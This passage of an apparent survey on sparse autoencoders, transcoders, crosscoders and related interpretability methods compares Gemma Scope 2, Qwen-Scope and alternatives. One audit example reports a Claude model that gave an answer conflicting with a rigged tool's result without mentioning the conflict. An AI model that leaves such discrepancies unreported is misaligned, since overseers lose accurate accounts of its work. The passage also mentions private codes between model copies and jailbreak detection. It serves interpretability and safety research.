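The residual stream carries most information forward from layer to layer, so separate SAEs at different layers learn the same features repeatedly. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give a hypothetical case in which two features combine to form a third, and all three persist through several layers. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents with many connections between them to describe this, while a crosscoder would need only three because its latents are shared across layers.

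A crosscoder may also find features that the model computes partly in one layer and partly in the next. A single-layer SAE would capture only part of such a feature.

In a basic crosscoder, each latent reads from all the layers at once, so later layers can influence a latent that is supposed to describe an earlier layer. Gemma Scope 2 uses a weakly causal version, in which each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones. Its crosscoders cover the same four layers in each model for which it offers a wider choice of SAEs.

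On an 18-layer model, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues found that a basic crosscoder did much better than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. But the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss, and the weakly causal version fell between the two. They also warn that the causal steps shown by a crosscoder probably differ from the model's. For example, a latent in layer 1 may appear to directly cause an effect in layer 10, even though the model passed that effect through every layer in between.

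Crosscoders may also find fewer features shared across layers than their design suggests. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders mostly learn features confined to one layer and detect known concepts less well than single-layer SAEs. Hiding random layers during training and giving the crosscoder a more compact set of weights raised its detection scores by 10 to 30 points on four models, including Gemma 2 2B.

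Gemma Scope 2's crosscoders could have the same weakness, because McDougall and colleagues built them from finished single-layer SAEs. The crosscoders' latents stayed fairly close to their starting directions during training. McDougall and colleagues see this as a sign that the single-layer latents were good approximations, but it could also mean that the starting point limited what the crosscoders learned.

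A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to computation. Each latent reads the residual stream before one MLP and helps predict the output of that MLP and every later one. A latent in the first layer needs a decoder direction for every layer, a latent in the second needs one fewer, and so on. A cross-layer transcoder for a model with L layers therefore needs L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices, compared with L for a set of single-layer transcoders.

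- Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so a cross-layer transcoder needs 351 decoder matrices.
- Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and would need 1,953, each of them larger because the model's activation vectors are longer.

This growth with the square of the number of layers is probably why Gemma Scope 2 has cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. Software that skips inactive latents keeps the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the weights still have to fit in memory. A cross-layer transcoder also needs all its layers at once during training, whereas single-layer transcoders can be trained one at a time. Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the obstacle is the resources required.

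To save training time, McDougall and colleagues assembled each cross-layer transcoder from single-layer ones, leaving out any latent that duplicated one from an earlier layer. They then lowered the target L0 over 50,000 steps.

### Do skip connections help?

McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections improved both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders, giving lower FVU at the same L0. The attribution graphs were also more compact, since fewer latents accounted for the same share of the influence. They compared the graphs on a single prompt, about an invented "National Data Authority", using the chat version of Gemma 3 1B.

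Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reached a less favourable result in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a collaboration between researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. They trained many kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small and tested them on 260 prompts. Their main measure was the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that a graph traces back to the input tokens. The rest comes from reconstruction errors, which the graph cannot explain.

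Skip connections again lowered the reconstruction error of single-layer transcoders, but the replacement score did not improve and was generally slightly worse, except in very sparse dictionaries. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the skip matrix passes on errors from earlier layers and amplifies them. Any correct prediction by the skip connection lowers the reconstruction error, even if it is made from those earlier errors, but the replacement score counts only the part of the prediction that comes from latents.

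The group saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a transcoder to change the model's predictions less. The predictions moved closer to the original model's, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries in a related way, so better predictions from those dictionaries don't guarantee better graphs.

The two results on skip connections may not conflict. On Llama 3.2 1B, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that skip transcoders had an advantage overall, though a smaller one than cross-layer transcoders. The results therefore favour skip connections in both models of about a billion parameters, but not in GPT-2, which is much smaller and older. The evidence for Gemma is weak, though, because it comes from one prompt and compact graphs can leave out a lot. Anyone can settle the question for Gemma 3 by computing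 replacement scores, because the suite includes every transcoder both with and without skip connections.

### Qwen-Scope's simpler recipe

The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* use Top-k, which keeps the k highest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero. The Qwen Team chose k = 50 and k = 100. There is no penalty to adjust, because k fixes L0 in advance.

The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents. With k = 1, the worked example still gives the correct output, because 2.0 is the highest score. With k = 2, the score of 1.6 is also kept, and the decoder returns (1.2, 3.2) instead of (1.2, 1.6). Training would adjust the directions to reduce such errors, but a simple token would still use as many latents as a complicated one.

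The evidence does not show a large difference in quality between Top-k and JumpReLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU matched or slightly beat Top-k on Gemma 2 9B, and human raters judged the two methods' latents about equally interpretable. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that BatchTopK, which lets the number of latents vary between tokens, beat Top-k on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2, but the results on Gemma were mixed.

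Top-k SAEs can also end up with many dead latents, which never fire. The Qwen Team followed *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI's paper on Top-k, and added a small training term that has dead latents reconstruct what the active ones miss. By the end of training, almost all the SAEs had a negligible number of dead latents. The team also left out extremely large activations, which occurred mostly on the first token of a text in two of the Qwen3 models. The dictionaries may be unreliable on those tokens as a result.

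Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues argue against this approach because SAEs on neighbouring layers learn very similar features, which wastes computing power. They suggest that anyone training several dictionaries for one model should consider transcoders instead. The repetition does little harm for steering and sorting data, the Qwen Team's main uses.

Qwen-Scope's dictionaries for the five ordinary models have 16 latents for every dimension of the activation vector. The two mixture-of-experts models also have wider dictionaries, with 64 latents per dimension.

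The mixture-of-experts models have short activation vectors for their size. Qwen3 30B-A3B uses vectors of 2,048 numbers, the same as Qwen3 1.7B, so training a wide dictionary takes fairly little compute. But the narrow dictionaries for these models all have k = 50 and the wide ones all have k = 100, so comparing them can't show whether a difference comes from the width or from k.

### What the suites cost

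The number of weights in an SAE is easy to estimate, because the encoder and the decoder each have one weight for every pair of latent and dimension. For Qwen3.5 27B, with 81,920 latents and vectors of 5,120 numbers, each layer needs

2 × 81,920 × 5,120 ≈ 839 million weights.

Over 64 layers, that comes to about 54 billion weights, twice as many as in the model itself. This covers one of the suite's two values of k. The same calculation for all seven Qwen models gives about 253 billion weights. Gemma Scope 2 is about four times as large.

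| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Over 20% of GPT-3's training | Not published | Not published |
| Stored data | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes | Not published |
| Weights in the dictionaries | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion | About 253 billion (calculated) |

Activations took up most of the storage for the first Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and recording 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 tebibytes. They stored the activations to train many SAEs on the same data, because keeping them for 10 to 100 days cost at most a tenth as much as running the model again.

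Once the activations existed, training one SAE with 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens would take about a day on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, at 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens. Training was expensive because the project involved more than 2,000 SAEs.

Outsiders can avoid much of the activation storage. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that saving activations for a billion tokens from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model would take more than 130 terabytes. Most researchers instead keep a small buffer of activations and refill it during training. This mixes the data less thoroughly, but the group found that even training without any shuffling had little effect on the final result. EleutherAI's training library computes activations as needed and stores none.

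## How well do the dictionaries describe their own models?

A latent found in Gemma may have no counterpart in Gemini because Gemini lacks the feature, or because Gemma lacks it too and the latent is a by-product of how the dictionary was trained. A match in Gemini would not prove that either model has the feature, since two dictionaries trained with the same recipe can contain the same artefact. The first question is therefore how well the dictionaries describe the open models, and the evidence is mixed. The dictionaries reconstruct activations fairly well and many latents have sensible labels, but neither result shows that the model uses those latents, and simpler tools often outperform the dictionaries on the same tasks.

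### What the suites report about themselves

McDougall and colleagues measured reconstruction on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens from the same kind of text as the training data. FVU was similar at all three sites in a layer, but the added loss was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for SAEs on attention or MLP outputs. This is probably because later layers take all their input from the residual stream, while an error in one sublayer's output affects only a small part of that input.

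They also scored the labels automatically. A language model read passages that did and did not make a latent fire, then wrote an explanation of the latent. A model was then given the explanation and a shuffled set of passages, and had to pick out the ones that made the latent fire. In Gemma 3 1B, rarely active latents scored somewhat better than frequently active ones. Wider dictionaries and higher L0 improved reconstruction but had little effect on these scores.

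McDougall and colleagues warn that the field has no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality. The main text of *Qwen-Scope* gives neither reconstruction nor labelling scores, so users of Alibaba's suite have to measure both themselves.

Reconstruction scores can also make a dictionary look better than it is. Many papers report how much of the loss an SAE "recovers", compared with replacing the activations with zeros. If a model has a loss of 2.0 on its own, 2.2 with an SAE inserted and 12.0 with zeros, the SAE recovers 9.8 of 10 points, or 98%. But the last few tenths of a point take the most compute to remove during training, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 can undo much of the training.

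*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually left a model performing no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate was for one SAE at one layer, and studying a circuit requires inserting several. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's SAEs, replied that comparing with zeroed activations gives "misleadingly big numbers". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind broadly agreed but thought it was hard to convert the loss in performance to compute well, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway. The estimate predates both current suites, but nobody has shown that the problem has gone away.

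### Would a second dictionary find the same latents?

If latents correspond to features of the model, retraining the dictionary from a different random start should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed and pairing latents with similar directions. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents had a counterpart in the second dictionary. They saw the same effect in three language models and with several kinds of SAE. Top-k SAEs, the kind in Qwen-Scope, were less consistent across seeds than older SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of activations.

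The other 70% are not necessarily artefacts. A model may have far more features than the dictionary can hold, so each run may find a different real subset. Two runs may also divide the same region of activation space differently, as seems to happen with the high-frequency latents in the previous section. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

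Gemma Scope 2 includes copies of dictionaries trained with different random seeds, which help check claims that a feature is absent from another model. If a Gemma latent has no match in a Gemini dictionary, a second Gemma dictionary might have lacked it too, so the missing match alone doesn't show that Gemini lacks the feature. Qwen-Scope has no such copies.

Absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a more general one on some inputs, causes similar trouble. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found it in hundreds of SAEs, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not fix it. In one of their examples, a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S did not fire on "short".

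Absorption makes a label look more reliable than it is. The S latent's strongest examples are all words starting with S, so the label seems right. The exceptions appear only if someone looks for S words on which the latent did not fire. For a latent about deception or fraud, those exceptions could be the cases an auditor most needs to catch. The Matryoshka training used for Gemma Scope 2 should make such gaps rarer, but McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem how many features a dictionary misses altogether and how much this matters.

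### Good labels for untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents are hard to label in a network with random weights, as they should be, since such a network has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomized versions of each. These included the model before training and a version with all the trained weights replaced by random numbers with the same average and spread. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector.

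Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 latents from each SAE, then used the labels to judge whether each latent had fired on highlighted tokens. The control scored close to chance. The randomized models scored much closer to the trained ones, and for Pythia 6.9B the results overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Several reconstruction measures also did not clearly separate trained from random models.

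A random network can score well because it still gives each word a consistent vector. A latent can respond to that vector and get an accurate label such as "the word Tuesday". Heap and colleagues found roughly this. In later layers, latents in the randomized models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, whereas those in the trained models responded to a wider variety. They conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that a dictionary has found something the model learned, and recommend comparing every result with one from a randomized model.

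McDougall and colleagues do not report such a comparison for Gemma Scope 2, and their labelling test resembles the one that random networks pass. If latents for single words appear in untrained networks, finding them in both Gemma and Gemini would be no evidence that the two models learned the same thing. Abstract latents are better candidates for such evidence.

### Correct sums by a different method

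A transcoder can also copy a model's output while getting the method wrong. Addition shows how this could happen. Suppose that a model stores the last digit of a number as an angle, with 36° for each unit. The digit 6 is then at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is the same as 180°, or the digit 5, and 6 + 9 does end in 5. One rule covers all 100 pairs of digits:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

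A transcoder latent can only add more or less of one fixed direction, so it cannot rotate a vector through a variable angle. The solution with the fewest active latents is a lookup table, in which one latent fires for "6 and 9" and writes "ends in 5", another fires for "6 and 8", and so on. If order is ignored, 55 latents cover every pair of digits. The reconstruction can be excellent with only one latent active per sum, but the description no longer includes the angles.

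The example is realistic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B store numbers on a helix, which combines circles like this one with a straight line for size. They propose that the models add by manipulating the helix. Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku instead contain lookup-table latents for addition. The models may add differently, but a transcoder could have produced a lookup table even if they don't.

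Settling this requires an experiment on the original MLP, because deleting a transcoder latent changes only the MLP's replacement. If the model holds a table, some part of the MLP should matter for 6 + 9 and hardly at all for 8 + 7, although both sums end in 5.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

An imperfect description of a model could still be useful if it helped people detect or change what the model does. Several groups tested this in 2025, mostly using the Gemma Scope dictionaries on Gemma 2, and compared the dictionaries with methods that need less compute.

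The best-known test is AxBench, by Wu, Arora and colleagues. For each of several hundred concepts, it measures how well a method can make Gemma 2 work the concept into its answers while still following instructions and writing fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89 out of 2 on average, compared with about 0.17 for SAE latents. A second task was to detect whether a text contains the concept, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SAE latents scored about 0.70, compared with about 0.94 for a direction computed by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

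The steering result may partly reflect a poor choice of latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that push the output towards it. The usual labels describe what a latent responds to in the input. Keeping only latents with a strong effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with methods trained on labelled examples, so SAEs are a reasonable option for steering but still not a clearly better one.

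For detection, the usual alternative to an SAE is a linear probe, a single direction fitted to labelled examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They chose conditions that ought to favour SAEs, such as very few examples, wrong labels, and test data that differs from the training data. SAEs did better on some datasets. But when the team used validation to pick the best method for each dataset, adding SAEs to the candidates gave no consistent improvement over ordinary methods alone.

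Google DeepMind's interpretability team got similar results with its own tools. In their March 2025 update, Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including types of jailbreak absent from the training set. A linear probe was close to perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE latent could not fit the training data well. About 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. SAEs trained on chat data closed roughly half the gap.

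After these results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. In its technical paper, McDougall and colleagues say they are "less excited" about new SAE architectures but interested in circuits and in debugging strange behaviour. They also invite others to find tasks on which SAEs can compete with simple baselines.

All of these tests start from a concept that the researchers already had in mind and could illustrate with examples, which favours probes. A developer who wants to monitor a flagship for a known danger is in the same position, so the results are a good reason to train a probe for that job rather than use a dictionary.

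### What Alibaba did with its dictionaries

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* gives a more favourable account, describing several practical uses on Qwen3 models, but the comparisons behind them vary a lot in quality.

For toxicity, the team counted how often each latent fired on toxic and on clean texts and picked those with the largest difference. It then classed a new text as toxic if any chosen latent fired anywhere in it. In English, this rule reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.90 on both Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. With a tenth of the labelled examples, it kept about 99% of its performance across 13 languages. Latents chosen on English text also worked fairly well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. But the report doesn't include a linear probe trained on the same examples, the method that beat SAEs in Google DeepMind's test.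 The latents therefore carry usable information about toxicity, but it is unclear whether they are a better choice than a probe.

The evidence on unwanted language switching is better, because the team tried two alternatives. It found that a latent for Chinese strengthens in the tokens just before a model switches to Chinese. Subtracting the latent's direction made the switch less likely, while subtracting an unrelated language's direction had almost no effect. The team then fine-tuned models with an extra penalty whenever the language latent rose above its usual level on text in other languages. The table shows the percentage of answers with unwanted text in each language after training on 210,000 examples.

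| Training | 1.7B, Chinese | 1.7B, Russian | 1.7B, Korean | 8B, Chinese | 8B, Russian | 8B, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| With a penalty that does not use the SAE | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| With the SAE penalty | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

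The SAE method was best in every column. Its lead was large on the small model but slight for Chinese on the 8B model, with 0.66% against 0.70% for both alternatives. In a run with 110,000 examples on the 8B model, all three methods lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by one to two points. The team reports that the method also worked on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which is evidence that it transfers between open models.

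For endless repetition, the team instead amplified the latents that grow stronger during a loop, to create examples that training would teach the model to avoid. Suppressing these latents in training could have damaged a useful ability, because they also fire when a user asks the model to repeat something. Repetition fell faster and much further than with ordinary reinforcement learning on all three models tested. The comparison does not show that this method needs a dictionary, since a developer could also produce repetitive answers by steering with a difference of averages or by pasting the same sentence many times. The team had first tried steering towards better answers, but this did not produce correct multi-step reasoning and could make the text less fluent.

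The final example is about safety training. The team looked for safety-related latents that the existing training examples never activated, and had a language model write new examples to activate them. Training Qwen3 8B on 4,000 real and 4,000 such examples gave a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 71.75% for 8,000 real examples and 72.00% when the synthetic half was generated without latents. This is a fair baseline, but the accuracy figure averages two kinds of error:

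| Safety training data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic without latents | 20.0% | 36.0% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic guided by latents | 24.0% | 20.5% |

The whole improvement came from refusing fewer harmless requests. It did not make the model harder to misuse, since slightly more attacks succeeded than with either alternative. That may still be a good tradeoff for a commercial assistant.

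### Dictionaries as a source of hypotheses

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs while accepting most of the negative results. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, they argue that the failures concern concepts researchers could already name. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must first know what to look for. A dictionary can suggest a concept nobody had thought of, which a probe or steering experiment can then test.

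The Qwen Team's work on repetition fits this description. The SAE was not trained to find repetition, and the team changed its choice of method because it found that one set of latents covers both endless loops and requested copying.

Instability between seeds does less harm here, because a second dictionary that yields different ideas is useful as long as someone tests them independently. Absorption still makes features miss cases, but a probe trained on a good set of examples won't necessarily miss the same ones.

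This division of labour also makes transfer easier, because labelled texts can be used with any model, while a latent's direction is useless in another model's coordinates. An outsider could find a candidate concept with Gemma Scope 2, then collect and publish texts with and without it. Google could use those texts to train a probe on Gemini and check whether removing the probe's direction changes Gemini's behaviour. Google would not need a dictionary for Gemini, but outsiders would depend on Google to run the test.

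### Reading neurons directly

Some researchers now think the dictionaries are unnecessary. Goodfire had retired the demo and programming interface built on its SAEs by February 2026, according to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. In the essay arguing against superposition, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata stresses that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job.

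In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) experimented on Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. On each pass through the model, they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its experts to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%, so the model depends mostly on a small number of strong activations.

They then had AI agents study individual neurons and write short descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, another model was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages that activated a neuron. This test is easy because random text rarely resembles the passages that activate a given neuron. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and filled in its strong activations from the description alone, which undid 73% of the damage relative to the best achievable result. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than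 anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to the sparsity figure, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest model, Gemma 3 27B, has 62 layers and so needed an average of about 4,600 neurons per layer. Gemma Scope 2's transcoders for the same model use 10 or 100 latents at most layers, though they were not held to the same loss.

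The reply also points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert in the count, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. The reply covers only sparsity, so Cammarata's 90% figure still lacks an independent check, which inneratom-ai plans to do next.

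Shone and Dunlap (2026), participants in Anthropic's Fellows program, reached conclusions closer to Goodfire's. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they suggest judging a neuron by what it adds to the output as well as by what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

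In practical tests, neurons performed much like SAEs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that steering open models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not in the MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, MLP neurons could replace transcoders, but residual-stream SAEs would still be useful.

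Neurons have an advantage for transfer because they come with the model, so there is no dictionary to train and no seed or sparsity penalty that could create an artefact. The rotation described in the first section also leaves every neuron's activation unchanged. Two separately trained models still have different neurons, so a description from Gemma does not carry over to Gemini. A developer could easily repeat the method on a flagship, but outsiders can use it only on open weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the labs knows whether the method works on their unpublished architectures, but expects that at least some of it would.

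### Descriptions in words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents an alternative to SAEs that represents an activation in ordinary text instead of a list of latents. One copy of the model describes the activation in words, and another reconstructs the activation from that description. The paper's stated reason for this approach is that SAEs and attribution graphs have taught researchers a lot, but people still have to interpret their output.

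Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries of text, because otherwise the first one writes nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, and the share of variance explained rises from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8 (an FVU of 0.2–0.4). The reward does not require the text to be true, so the copies could in principle develop a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that they depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

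The descriptions have helped in real audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had become convinced, on thin evidence, that the user's native language was not English. The team then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. Alibaba treated a similar symptom in Qwen by suppressing a latent, whereas here the descriptions helped find a cause that the developer could remove.

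The main weakness is that the descriptions make false statements about the text at a substantial rate, which more training did not reduce. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens. Claims about the model's own thinking are harder to check because there is no text to compare them with. In one test, the team changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. The steering worked about half the time.

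Dictionaries are one way to check the descriptions. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph built from SAE latents supported this, since a latent for "ends in 91" was active before the tool ran. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions to suggest an explanation, then more resource-intensive methods to test it. Anthropic also continues to develop SAEs. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes early work by Fellows on SAEs that average activations over a whole turn of a conversation.

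Anthropic has trained these autoencoders for both Claude and open models, so the method works on closed and open models. This is clearer evidence of method transfer than most dictionary techniques have, although outsiders can verify only the open-model results. Each new model needs its own pair of copies and its own reinforcement learning, so larger flagships require more compute.

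## Do the same features appear in different models?

If different models represent the same features, a tool trained on one model could save work on another, and a feature's label might hold in both. Tests on open models suggest that a base model and its chat version share most of their features. Models from different companies also seem to share many features, but much of the measured agreement comes from training a dictionary or a map to produce it.

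### From a base model to its chat version

The easiest case is a base model and its chat version, because the chat version starts from the base model's weights. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a middle layer of three base models and on the same layer of their chat versions, then tested each SAE on the other model in its pair. On Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base SAE worked almost as well on the chat model as an SAE trained for it. On Mistral, the base SAE raised the chat model's loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the chat SAE. It also activated more latents (an L0 of 126 compared with 101) and left more variance unexplained (an FVU of 0.39 compared with 0.31).

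The swap failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, where chat training had changed the weights unusually much. It also failed on the fewer than 1% of tokens with very large activations, mostly the marker that opens a text and some line breaks. These errors spread to later tokens, so the team excluded the high-activation tokens from its main comparisons. Fine-tuning the Mistral base SAE on 5 million tokens solved the problem, compared with the 800 million used to train a chat SAE from scratch.

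*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six newer pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and measured the effects of changing the text and changing the model separately. Switching from pretraining text to conversations, while keeping the base model, raised the base SAE's FVU by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2–3%, so the kind of text mattered more than the extra training. The SAEs lost hardly any accuracy on the Qwen models, perhaps because the base versions had already seen many conversations. This is encouraging for users of Qwen-Scope, which mostly covers base models, though from later generations.

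A dictionary can fit both a base model and its chat version even if they use its latents differently. Galichin and colleagues examined the tokens on which the two models' activations differed most, roughly 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, the latents active in the base model and those active in the chat model overlapped by only 10–50%. The researchers propose that chat training mostly changes when existing features fire instead of creating new ones, which they call feature drift. If so, a label written for the base model can be wrong for the chat model even though the latent's direction still fits the chat model's activations.

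Their main example is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Subtracting the chat model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones gives a direction that controls whether it refuses. The team tried to rebuild this direction from the base model's dictionary. When they used the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, removing the resulting direction cut the share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%. When they used the 64 that responded most in the base model, the share fell only to about 70%. The two sets shared only five latents.

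The base dictionary therefore contains directions that matter for refusal in the chat model. It is less clear whether chat training adds anything new, because the better of the two reconstructions still missed 74% of the refusal direction, measured by squared length. Earlier work with crosscoders trained on both models together had found concepts with no direction in the base model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the usual sparsity penalty can make a shared concept look specific to one model.

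Gemma Scope 2 makes it possible to study smaller changes. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained the chat version of Gemma 3 1B further on four separate tasks, including school mathematics and refusing harmful requests, and ran the original dictionaries on the resulting models. The activations hardly changed direction, and their cosine similarity with the originals stayed at 0.96 or above (1 means the same direction). The latents changed far more, and their similarity at layer 22 was 0.557 after 2,000 examples of a logical inference task.

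Chopra takes this as evidence that fine-tuning rewrites narrow parts of what the model represents. Some of the drop could come from the dictionary's thresholds, though. In the worked example from the first section, the activation (1.2, 1.6) gave the code (0, 0, 2.0). Moving the activation slightly to (1.0, 1.9) lifts the second score above the threshold of 1.8, and the code becomes (0, 1.9, 2.12). The two activations have a similarity of 0.99, but their codes have a similarity of only 0.74. Adding random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change would show how much of the drop comes from the thresholds.

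### Stitching models of different sizes

A larger model usually has longer activation vectors, so a smaller model's dictionary can't be applied to it directly. Model stitching gets around this by fitting a map between the residual streams of two models, so that a computation can begin in one and finish in the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used affine maps, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant. They ran both models on the same text and fitted one map in each direction to minimise the squared error, with an extra penalty when the two maps failed to undo each other.

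The same maps can carry an SAE from the small model to the large one. Let P and p be the matrix and constant that take the large model's activations down to the small model, and Q and q those that go back up. Sending a large-model activation x down, through the SAE and up again gives

f = σ(E(Px + p) + b) = σ(EPx + (Ep + b))

x̂ = Q(Df + c) + q = QDf + (Qc + q)

This is an ordinary SAE for the large model, with EP as its encoder matrix and QD as its decoder matrix. The rotated model in the first section had the activation (−1.6, 1.2). The right map for that model is the rotation, which turns the dictionary's third direction from (0.6, 0.8) into (−0.8, 0.6). The turned direction's score on the rotated activation is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 2.0, the same as before.

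Real models differ by more than a rotation. The table gives the loss on ordinary text for each model Chen and colleagues used and for the stitched combinations.

| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Begins in small, ends in large | Begins in large, ends in small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
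| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues' description of the stitched models as close to the originals is fair for GPT-2 but overstates the Gemma results. A stitched model that began in Gemma 2 2B and ended in the 9B model had a loss of 3.28, much worse than the 2B model alone.

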